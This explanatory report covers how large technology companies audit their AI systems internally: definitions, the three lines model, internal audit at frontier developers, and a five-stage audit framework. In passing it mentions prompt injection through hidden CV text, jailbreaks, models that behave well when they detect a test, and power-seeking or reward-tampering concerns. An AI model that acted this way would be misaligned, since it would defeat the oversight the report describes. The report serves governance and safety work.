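# Internal AI auditing inside large technology companies: how it is done, why it mostly yields documents, and what limits it

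## What an internal AI audit is and how companies came to do them

In an internal AI audit, a company's own employees judge its AI systems against stated expectations, working apart from the engineers who built those systems. The systems range from programs that sort job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In large technology companies, the auditing is usually done by a responsible-AI team, which works to find and reduce harms such as bias or loss of privacy, or by a safety team, which tests whether a model could do serious damage or help someone else do it. These employees can inspect training data, code and model internals that outsiders seldom see, but the company decides what they examine, what it fixes and what it publishes. Much of the dispute over internal audits comes from this combination of close access and company control.

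### Audits, evaluations, red-team exercises and compliance reviews

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. Employees auditing their employer's system can still count as independent if they are adequately separate from the people who built it, or if the audit follows a process distinct from the engineering process. The target must be concrete, such as a product, a model or a dataset, so a study of a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not count. Expectations can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical limit. The assessment must also inform a consequential judgement about the system, which excludes much academic work on fairness in the abstract.

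A company might build a program that reads job applications and picks the people a recruiter will interview. One of the engineers who built it could then run it on a few thousand old applications and count how often its picks match the recruiters'. This is an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The people who built a system can evaluate it themselves, and a score counts as a failure only if someone has said beforehand which scores would fail.

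In a red-team exercise on the same program, testers look for ways to break it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), describes the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find a system's weak points, usually by a dedicated team using an attacker's methods. Testers might hide an instruction to the program in white text at the foot of a CV, or submit the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Such tests can prove that a failure is possible, but they give little idea of how often it occurs among real applicants. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing and recommends combining it with the other parts.

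A compliance review starts from a rule. New York City, for instance, requires yearly audits of AI hiring tools, and a reviewer might check only whether the company had obtained this year's audit and filed the papers, which can be done without looking at any hiring decisions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "compliance audit" for a fuller check of whether the system itself meets the relevant laws, regulations and company policies. When people separate from the system's builders do this fuller check, it is an audit that takes its expectations from those rules.

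For an audit of the hiring program, a separate team names the program and its version and writes down the expectation before testing. A common one in hiring is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women get through to interview. The rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and 21 divided by 30 is 0.7, which is below 0.8. The team records a finding, attaches the evidence and takes it to a manager who is accountable for it. The counting is ordinary evaluation, which *Audit Cards* (2025) describes as the assessment that runs inside an audit. The paper lists benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), red-teaming and user studies among the forms it can take.

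### Who counts as an internal auditor

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own team carries out first-party audits, and contractors carry out second-party audits. Third-party auditors, such as journalists, academics or civil society groups, have no contract with the company. Of the 152 people who answered the survey, 56 had taken part in an audit, and only 12 described themselves as first-party auditors.

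Companies have a commercial interest in these labels. The candidate-screening firm pymetrics hired the researchers Wilson and Mislove to examine its code and test its system on deliberately biased data. It then marketed the published study as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. The study was a second-party audit under the categories in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

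Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contractual relationship to the audit target "internal", which includes the outside firms that the largest online platforms and search engines must hire under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The platform selects the auditor and, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) bars the platform from interfering with the auditor's methods or conclusions. It also directs the platform to check beforehand whether the firm has sold it other services, such as consultancy on the systems under audit. These protections put the auditor in a very different position from a salaried employee whose manager sets the tasks.

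*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "internal audit" in its ordinary sense, an audit by an organisation's own audit team. From here on, this report does the same, and uses "third-party audit" for any audit by an outside body, whoever pays for it.

| Who carries out the audit | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Birhane and colleagues | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees separate from the builders | First-party | Internal | Internal |
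| A firm the company chooses to hire | Second-party | Internal | Third-party |
| A firm a platform must hire under Article 37 | Second-party | Internal | Third-party |
| Journalists or academics with no contract | Third-party | External | Third-party |

### What the auditor can see

Auditors describe their access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines these levels by what an investigator can obtain, regardless of their job. An investigator with black-box access has only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and can submit applications to the hiring program and see who gets an interview. Grey-box access adds records of the system in use, such as logs, the standing instructions to the model and traces of its actions, but not the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). White-box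 access includes the training data and weights, along with the training settings and the pipeline that produced the model. The white-box investigator is typically a company examining its own model, and Vadlamani and colleagues likewise match internal teams with white-box access and outside researchers with black-box access. However, an internal team may have only grey-box access if its company built the product on another firm's model. Grey-box is the least settled of the three terms, and Brundage and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's workings, such as its intermediate reasoning or the raw scores behind each output.

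### From outside critics to company teams

Outsiders carried out the audits that first drew wide attention. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend. It found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness called calibration, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has fixed the criterion first.

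Two years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, which tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Birhane and colleagues credit the study with improving the products it tested and helping to establish algorithmic auditing as a field. They also found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in the conference proceedings they searched, and judged that the practical effect of such work was often unclear.

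Companies were meanwhile publishing AI principles and setting up teams to apply them. This was voluntary governance, meaning rules and promises that a company chooses to adopt and that no authority can enforce as such. An internal audit of the hiring program against the company's own principles is part of voluntary governance, unlike the yearly audit that New York City's law requires. In an Article 37 audit under EU law, the auditor gives one opinion on the platform's legal obligations and a separate one on each voluntary code of conduct.

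In 2018, the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Such internal findings rarely become public. In 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?* described first-party audits as common at large technology companies and named teams at Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Twitter and Snap. Some of these teams also worked with outsiders. After users noticed bias in how Twitter's software cropped photographs, the company released the code in 2021 and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate harm.

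The broadest evidence on how this work developed comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build or oversee AI in industry. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found no new papers. They searched for studies from 2018 onward, the year they say most technology companies began to engage actively in responsible AI. The studies they found date from 2019 to August 2025.

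In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often individual advocates or developers reacting to a public incident. Some found bias "by happenstance", and others raised the issue in "water cooler conversations". Studies from 2023 onwards describe work that is more like an ordinary corporate function. Participants include responsible-AI engineers, AI ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies have dedicated pipelines for fairness testing, and documentation has become a standard task for designated staff. Deng and colleagues call this an incomplete shift from ad hoc advocacy to professional roles.

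That finding rests mostly on what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants; three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers also interviewed different people across studies, so the growing number of specialists in the literature may partly reflect whom they recruited. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which is good evidence of a change in attitudes but not in the number of jobs.

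The studies are also heavily Western, and only nine include participants from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, but the United States is the largest source on either figure. All nine authors have published papers of the kind the review covers, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they were partly assessing their own field's work and, for those five, their employer's industry. Even so, they report at length that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than product launches. It seems safe to conclude that formal roles now exist in a fair number of large Western companies, but it is much less clear how many people hold them and what authority they have.

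### Safety teams at frontier developers

The review covers less about the newest kind of internal auditor. Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed concern older, predictive systems, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. These companies develop frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their safety work became public during the 2020s, largely through their own publications. OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and in 2023 it published a system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

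The two kinds of team look for different harms. Brundage and colleagues list four risks that frontier audits should cover: deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of or tampering with models and data; and social effects such as addiction to AI. A fairness team typically asks which groups a system serves badly and whether the people it is used to judge have any recourse.

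The research that both kinds of team draw on is similarly divided. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Concerns about racial disparity, injustice and lack of recourse appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models and agents that tamper with their own reward signals were concerns of the safety papers. They classified the texts with a language model, checked a sample by hand, and found that 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the two traditions as sharing a concern with human values but differing in methods, origins and institutional homes. Neither paper examined teams inside companies, where fairness and safety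 specialists may well work in the same department.

The two fields still overlap considerably. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both work on opaque models, misleading benchmarks, undocumented data, malicious use and weak governance, and study red-teaming methods. For the hiring program, a fairness team would compare interview rates between men and women, while a safety team would test whether hidden text in a CV could take control of the program. Both teams would need the program's logs, and both would be concerned if applicants learned to exploit hidden text and other people lost interviews as a result.

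The teams also differ in how firm a standard they can apply. Fairness auditors can borrow a threshold from existing regulation, such as the four-fifths rule, even if they argue over whether it is the right one. Safety is less well defined, and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety work relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". A safety team may therefore have to write its own standard before it can audit.

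## Setting up the team: mandate, reporting line and staff

A team that writes its own safety standard also needs the authority to hold engineers to it. If that authority comes from the executive in charge of the product, that executive can take it away. Banks and their supervisors faced this problem before AI companies did, and many of them adopted the three lines model.

### The three lines model

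The model sorts people by their relation to a risk. The first line is the managers and staff who provide the product and own the risks it creates. The second line gives them specialist help, and monitors and challenges how they handle those risks. The third line checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors. On 8 July 2026, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published a revised version of the model in its *Statements of Position* and kept internal audit as the independent third line.

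Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains that second-line staff should keep enough distance from operations to notice patterns and emerging risks. Internal auditors may give advice but may not make decisions for management. The sharpest boundary is between the second line and the third, internal audit. In *CAE Roadblocks* (2026), IIA-Australia places the first two lines inside line management and internal audit outside it.

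The hiring program's engineers and product manager are the first line because they own the risk that the program turns away qualified women. The second line is a responsible-AI team that sets the four-fifths limit, supplies the test and argues with the product manager about a ratio of 0.7. An internal auditor in the third line would ask whether that team had tested every release, whether anyone else could reproduce its figures, and what the product manager did after learning of the 0.7 ratio.

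In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out where the staff of AI companies would fall within the three lines. The first line runs from research leads and the managers of individual products up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Risk-management and legal teams make up the second line, although lawyers who make compliance decisions themselves belong to the first. Schuett thought that safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could also do second-line work, but he generally advised against it, partly because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

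Most of what such teams do fits the second line, however they see their role, because they write policies, advise developers and review products before release, all within the management structure. They can still conduct an internal audit of the hiring program in the ordinary sense, since they did not build it. In the accounting profession, however, "internal audit" refers to the internal audit function, a unit that reports to the board and assesses how the whole company manages risk. This unit would audit the responsible-AI team, among other things.

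Some teams do both first-line and second-line work. Safety engineers who build a chatbot's filters are in the first line for those filters, even if they also challenge other teams' work. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, Marks raises the same difficulty about information security staff, who both run controls and advise on them. He complains that the IIA's 2026 definition of the second line is so broad, and gives so few examples, that it no longer makes clear who belongs there.

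The model is popular, but little evidence supports it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, concerned internal audit alone. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The audits may have reduced the risk or merely reassured the managers. Critics warn that second-line staff see only what the first line chooses to show them, and that when several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may leave it to the others.

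### What the audit profession requires

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set out how a company should establish an internal audit function. The chief audit executive, who heads the function, draws up a charter and the board approves it. The charter states the function's purpose, its mandate (what it may examine and which services it provides) and its position in the organisation.

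The chief audit executive reports directly to the board. The board authorises the executive's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and asks whether anyone has restricted the auditors' work. The IIA recommends that the board and the executive meet without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Auditors must have unrestricted access to the data, records, people and premises that their mandate requires. The IIA counts a manager's delay in handing over information as interference.

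The IIA also requires that when a chief audit executive runs another function, such as compliance, someone else audits it. If the extra job was temporary, an independent third party must cover that area during the assignment and for the next 12 months. Many responsible-AI teams could not meet this condition, because they write the company's AI policy, coach product teams in applying it and then review the results. If they audited how well the policy worked, they would be judging their own work.

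Other parts of the standards are more flexible. The chief audit executive can agree with the board and senior management that a particular condition is unnecessary, if the chief documents the reasons and the alternative safeguards. The board gives only "input" on the chief's pay, and the IIA considers it good practice for the chief to report to the chief executive on administrative matters. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), the IIA advises auditors to coordinate with the risk and compliance teams, so that the board gets one picture of the company's risks instead of several partial ones. Many companies have no obligation to set up an internal audit function at all.

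### The case for an internal audit function at frontier developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should have one. His argument starts with the board, whose non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information. Those executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large the company's risks are, and a chief audit executive can then tell the board how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out flaws in its method.

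At a frontier developer, the method in question is often a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Schuett gives four reasons why the results might mislead a board:

- The company may never have tested for the capability that matters.
- A model's behaviour in the laboratory may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the world.
- The people who built the model often run the tests, and they want to release it.
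- Most tests look only at behaviour, so they could miss a model that behaves well because it has detected the test.

An internal auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

The incentives are stronger still when a company judges whether it has kept its own safety promises. In their safety frameworks, the leading developers have promised to pause development or deployment if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview those involved and read the documents to check whether the company is following the intent of its promises as well as the wording.

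He also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, though he concedes that this is not one of its usual roles. He imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor who does not answer to management could take the matter to the board without any secrets leaving the company.

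The first objection Schuett considers is that audits slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments and added weeks or months. He replies that such a delay could benefit the company as well as the public, since Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That loss shows how expensive a rushed launch can be, but an auditor of risk management would not necessarily have caught a wrong answer in a demonstration.

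Another objection is that executives may use informal influence to bypass the formal reporting line and capture the auditors. Schuett noted in his 2022 paper that people in other industries often see internal auditors as arriving too late and siding with management. He attributes this to how companies set up the function and whom they hire, and recommends outside auditors as a complement. His explanation is a fair defence of internal audit as an idea, but it also means that outsiders learn little from knowing only that a company has an internal audit function.

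Staff are hard to find because internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

Schuett also argues against relying on outside auditors or existing staff instead of an internal audit function. Outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and they usually see the company at a single moment. He knew of no existing staff who were independent of management and whose main job was to assess whether risk management worked. He does not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and thinks regulators may eventually have to require companies to have an internal audit function.

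### What to audit

Schuett left open what such a function would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes up that question and distinguishes three levels of audit.

A model-level audit examines the model itself. Auditors ask whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attacks. The comparison of men's and women's interview rates for the hiring program would also be a model-level audit. Such an audit is the most direct way to learn what a model can do, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Its findings also go out of date quickly as people discover new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Even filters that work well don't stop someone from stealing the model's weights.

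A system-level audit examines the controls around the model. Auditors might check who can access an unreleased model, what the logs record and whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alert. They can use established methods from IT and cybersecurity auditing, and their findings stay valid longer because companies change this infrastructure less often than they change the model. Such an audit can show whether staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

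A governance-level audit examines how the company makes decisions, including who approves a release, what information they have and whether anyone can stop them. Auditors work mainly from interviews and documents, so this level is the cheapest and least disruptive. It is also the easiest to satisfy with documents alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

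Gomez and colleagues conclude that each level covers weaknesses in the others. A frontier developer probably has the strongest reason to begin with the system and governance levels. Outside organisations already test some models before release, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide controls or compliance with the safety frameworks.

### Whom to hire

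Gomez and colleagues also compare three ways of staffing the function. An in-house team gets to know the company's systems, stays long enough to see whether managers fix the problems, and can examine sensitive material without sending it outside. Outsiders may still suspect the team of "marking one's own homework". This is a real risk if the company recruits its auditors from the safety team, since they could end up auditing controls they had recently designed. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a cooling-off period.

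At the other extreme, a company can outsource nearly all of the work. The IIA still treats this as internal audit, though by this report's definitions it is a third-party audit. An established firm can start quickly, brings tested methods and looks more independent. The British bank Monzo outsourced the whole function in 2018, later shared it between employees and outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Outsourcing is harder for a frontier developer, which would have to share its most sensitive information with another company or accept a shallower audit. The audit firm may also have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer consultancy or software.

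Under co-sourcing, an employed chief audit executive controls the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues favour this option because it combines inside knowledge with outside expertise and lets the company keep the most sensitive material among its own staff. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. This protected Anthropic's secrets but meant that METR could have missed an error in those answers.

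All three options are hard to reconcile with the IIA's rule of unrestricted access, because theft of a frontier model's weights could cause catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in secure rooms or in monitored, time-limited sessions. If the company still refuses access to something important, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

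The paper analyses options but does not test any of them. It draws on auditing standards, banking rules and published safety work. Its ratings of cost and risk are its authors' own judgements, which nobody can yet check against a track record from a frontier developer.

### How the companies are organised

Microsoft describes its arrangements in its *Artificial Intelligence overview*. Responsibility starts with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee provides oversight and guidance. Its president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council, where business leaders and staff from research, policy and engineering discuss the main problems.

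The Office of Responsible AI does much of the daily work. It sets company-wide policy, defines the governance structures and reviews sensitive uses of AI. The team developing a product fills in an Impact Assessment, recording how the product meets each goal in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. These figures don't measure how many releases the reviewers stopped.

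The office is clearly a second-line team. It writes rules, gives advice and reviews other people's products, and Microsoft describes it as advancing the development and deployment of AI. The council is closer still to the builders, since one of its two leaders is the chief technology officer, a post Schuett gives as an example of the top of the first line. This may well help get changes made, because engineers have reason to listen to a chief technology officer, but it is a poor arrangement for judging whether that officer's own organisation has taken too much risk.

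Microsoft also has an internal audit function. Schuett reported in 2022 that all the big technology companies seemed to have one, but that these teams often neglected AI's risks to society. Microsoft describes no role for internal audit in its overview of AI governance, and does not explain who may overrule the Office of Responsible AI. Nadella presumably can, because the office is part of a structure that starts with him.

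Schuett gives an outline of three frontier developers as they stood in 2024, based on public information:

- **OpenAI** had a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks and had announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. Under its Preparedness Framework, the board took part in certain decisions and could overrule senior management.
- **Google DeepMind** had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which was mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI principles.
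- **Anthropic** required its board to approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove some of the directors.

As far as Schuett could tell, none of the three had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic had real powers over safety decisions but therefore lacked an independent source of information inside the company. Schuett illustrates the danger with the OpenAI board's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett warns that many details were not public and that nobody can say whether an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

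Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team had the task closest to an auditor's. The company gave it an explicit mandate to show by experiment how its methods for controlling its models could fail, and in 2025 Anthropic published an internal stress-testing review of its sabotage report alongside METR's review. A team with that mandate has good reason to look for problems. But its work is technical, and an internal audit function would also have to check whether executives acted on the team's findings.

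### Five questions about independence

An auditor's independence depends on who controls the work. Five questions cover most of that control, and the table compares the auditing profession's answers to them with what Microsoft has published about its Office of Responsible AI.

| Question | IIA standards | Office of Responsible AI, as Microsoft describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The board approves the charter and the audit plan | The office, which is part of management, sets the policy and defines the governance structures |
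| Who grants access? | The board works with management to secure unrestricted access | No general right of access stated; product teams document their own systems |
| Who receives the report? | The board | A board committee oversees the programme; no recipient named for individual reviews |
| Who decides the auditor's pay and job? | The board authorises appointment and removal, and gives input on pay | Not stated |
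| Who permits publication? | Auditors may not disclose confidential information without authority or a duty to do so | Not stated; the company publishes totals in its annual report |

The office answers to management on scope, and Microsoft's description gives an outsider no assurance of independence on the next three questions. The office may be more independent in some of these respects than the description shows. For instance, Microsoft also measures risks through a central testing platform, so its reviewers need not rely entirely on what product teams write about themselves. An outsider could reasonably ask the company whether the office may inspect any system it chooses, and whether the board committee sees the reviews in which the office and a product team disagreed.

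The office's work can be useful despite these answers. Because the office is part of management, it can advise teams while they can still change a product, and an internal audit function would struggle to examine thousands of features a year. But the board would need someone else to tell it whether the office's reviews were any good.

Even an internal audit team that met every IIA standard would give the public little information. The IIA forbids auditors to release confidential findings to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. The profession designed its safeguards to ensure that the board gets truthful information from inside the company, and left the company to decide what to tell anyone else.

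## Carrying out an audit, from scope to report

A large company releases more AI products and features than its auditors can examine in depth, so they first choose a few to audit.

### Choosing what to audit

Internal auditors in other industries start with a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and scores each risk by its likelihood and impact. Gomez and colleagues drew up a sample register for a frontier developer. Theft of a model's weights by a foreign state and use of a model for a catastrophic cyberattack each score 15. A test that fails to detect a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. The auditors also consider how well the company controls each risk and spend most of their time where the remaining risk is highest.

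Because auditors can't inspect a risk directly, they trace how it would lead to harm and look for the points where the company should be able to stop it. For a cyberattack, these include the tests of the model's hacking ability, the filters on its answers, the monitoring of its users, the incident response team and the decision to release the model. The audit plan for the coming year covers some of these. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues sets aside 100 days for the capability tests in the first quarter, 100 for the filters in the second and 80 for incident response in the third.

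An audit plan will miss any system that is not on the company's list, and many companies have no complete list. Auditors interviewed for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) described companies without even a basic inventory of their models. The study draws on interviews with 34 people at 23 organisations in 2022. Only five of those organisations employed internal auditors, who worked in finance, telecommunications, retail and insurance. The study is therefore better evidence of how people audit AI in general than of what happens inside large technology companies.

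Other companies have a review process but let product teams decide whether to use it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which drew on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, most of them large technology firms, found that teams used reviews unevenly where they were optional. Optional reviews probably miss some of the teams that most need one. A board member can check the list for gaps by looking for a few products that the company advertises.

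### How often to return

Audit plans and audit findings both go out of date. The IIA requires internal auditors to reassess the risks behind the plan at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues show why a year may be too long at a frontier developer. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the attackers left most of the work to the model. Updating the plan requires little beyond the chief audit executive's time.

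Repeating an audit costs much more. In most industries, auditors return to high-risk areas every year and to low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think an annual audit suits a developer's decision-making and its more stable security controls. It suits models less well because, by their figures, major releases come about 110 days apart, so a finding may concern a model the company has already replaced. Some of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed had gone back to a system and found the company no longer used it.

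Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each one takes weeks of work from the auditors and the safety engineers who answer their questions. Audits this frequent are uncommon even in high-risk industries. Gomez and colleagues would use them only after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability, when the board needs to know whether a fix is still working several months later.

Auditors can carry out an ad hoc review when a sudden problem arises, such as when someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak or a manager releases a model without the required approval. Such a review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. In continuous auditing, software checks the controls and reports problems almost at once. This places little burden on staff, but the company has to build and maintain the software, and someone has to audit it.

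Gomez and colleagues recommend a mixture. For the hiring program, the company could calculate interview rates automatically every week, audit the whole process once a year and order an extra review if the rate for women suddenly fell. The most common sign of a neglected schedule is a version number in the latest audit report that doesn't match the version in use, which is easy to check.

### The five-stage framework

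*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known procedure for internal AI audits. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google. The paper divides an audit into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and recommends doing it during development, before anyone outside the company uses the system. It describes the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report.

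The worked example is set at Company X, a fictional consultancy that builds AI systems to order and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The example shows how the stages of an audit fit together, but because it is fictional, it is not evidence that such an audit would catch real problems.

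### Scoping

The product team gives the auditors a requirements document, which explains what the system should do, and a statement of the principles it should follow. The auditors study the system's purpose and look at how similar systems have fared elsewhere. They do little work on the system itself at this point.

They then produce two documents. The ethical review covers who the system will affect and whether its purpose fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not recognise their own assumptions. The social impact assessment describes how the system could change people's lives, including their health, rights or communities, and how severe the harm could be in this setting. For example, a faulty screening tool could contribute to a child's death or to the needless separation of a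 family, while a faulty smile detector would mostly annoy or exclude customers.

Schiff and colleagues found that the auditors they interviewed dealt mainly with data scientists, engineers, executives and compliance staff, and only in a few cases sought out members of the public. The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, partly because clients wanted to prepare for regulation. If an auditor interviews only employees, the scope is probably too narrow.

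A principle such as fairness doesn't tell a tester how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and Raji and colleagues raise that question only in the last stage of their framework. By then everyone has seen the results, and a team that has just measured a gap of four percentage points will be tempted to set the limit at five. It would be safer for the auditors to write down the limit as the audit criterion during scoping, as the hiring auditors did with the four-fifths rule. If the limit first appears in the final report, a reader has reason to suspect that someone chose it to fit the result.

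### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out how the system works and who is responsible for each part. They draw up a map of the people involved, a list of contacts, and diagrams of the system and its development. They also review records of earlier versions and interview the engineers.

The interviews matter because a series of sensible decisions can add up to a bad system. One engineer may choose a dataset because it is large, and another may set a cut-off score because it gives the best overall accuracy, without either knowing what the other has assumed. Choosing a cut-off also means trading one kind of mistake for another. Too many false alarms from the child-abuse tool will overwhelm social workers and may break up families that could have recovered, while too many missed cases will leave children in danger. Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can make this choice without stating whose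 interests come first, and an accuracy figure does not show that the choice has been made.

Mapping often goes wrong because nobody is responsible for an important component. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a product manager could not tell whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. On the map, this kind of gap appears as a component with no name beside it, or with the name of a whole department.

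### Ranking the failures

During mapping, Raji and colleagues also start a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method aircraft and car makers have long used, and they update it after testing. A team works through a system part by part and lists how each part could fail, with the likely causes and effects. The list should cover more than the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes failures that begin with tools, staff and governance, such as an outside service that changes its data format or a rule that leaves staff unsure whom to tell about a problem.

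The team usually ranks the failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). The result, called the risk priority number, runs from 1 to 1,000.

Suppose the photo booth stores its pictures. A thief who copied them would do serious harm and might go unnoticed. A more frequent problem is that the camera may not respond to some customers, such as autistic people or those from cultures where people smile differently for photographs. Each failure would do less harm, and staff would notice it quickly. The scores in this table are illustrative.

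| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the stored photographs | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| The camera ignores some customers' smiles | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
| Someone steals the photographs, after the company installs an alarm | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| A rare catastrophe that is almost impossible to detect | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

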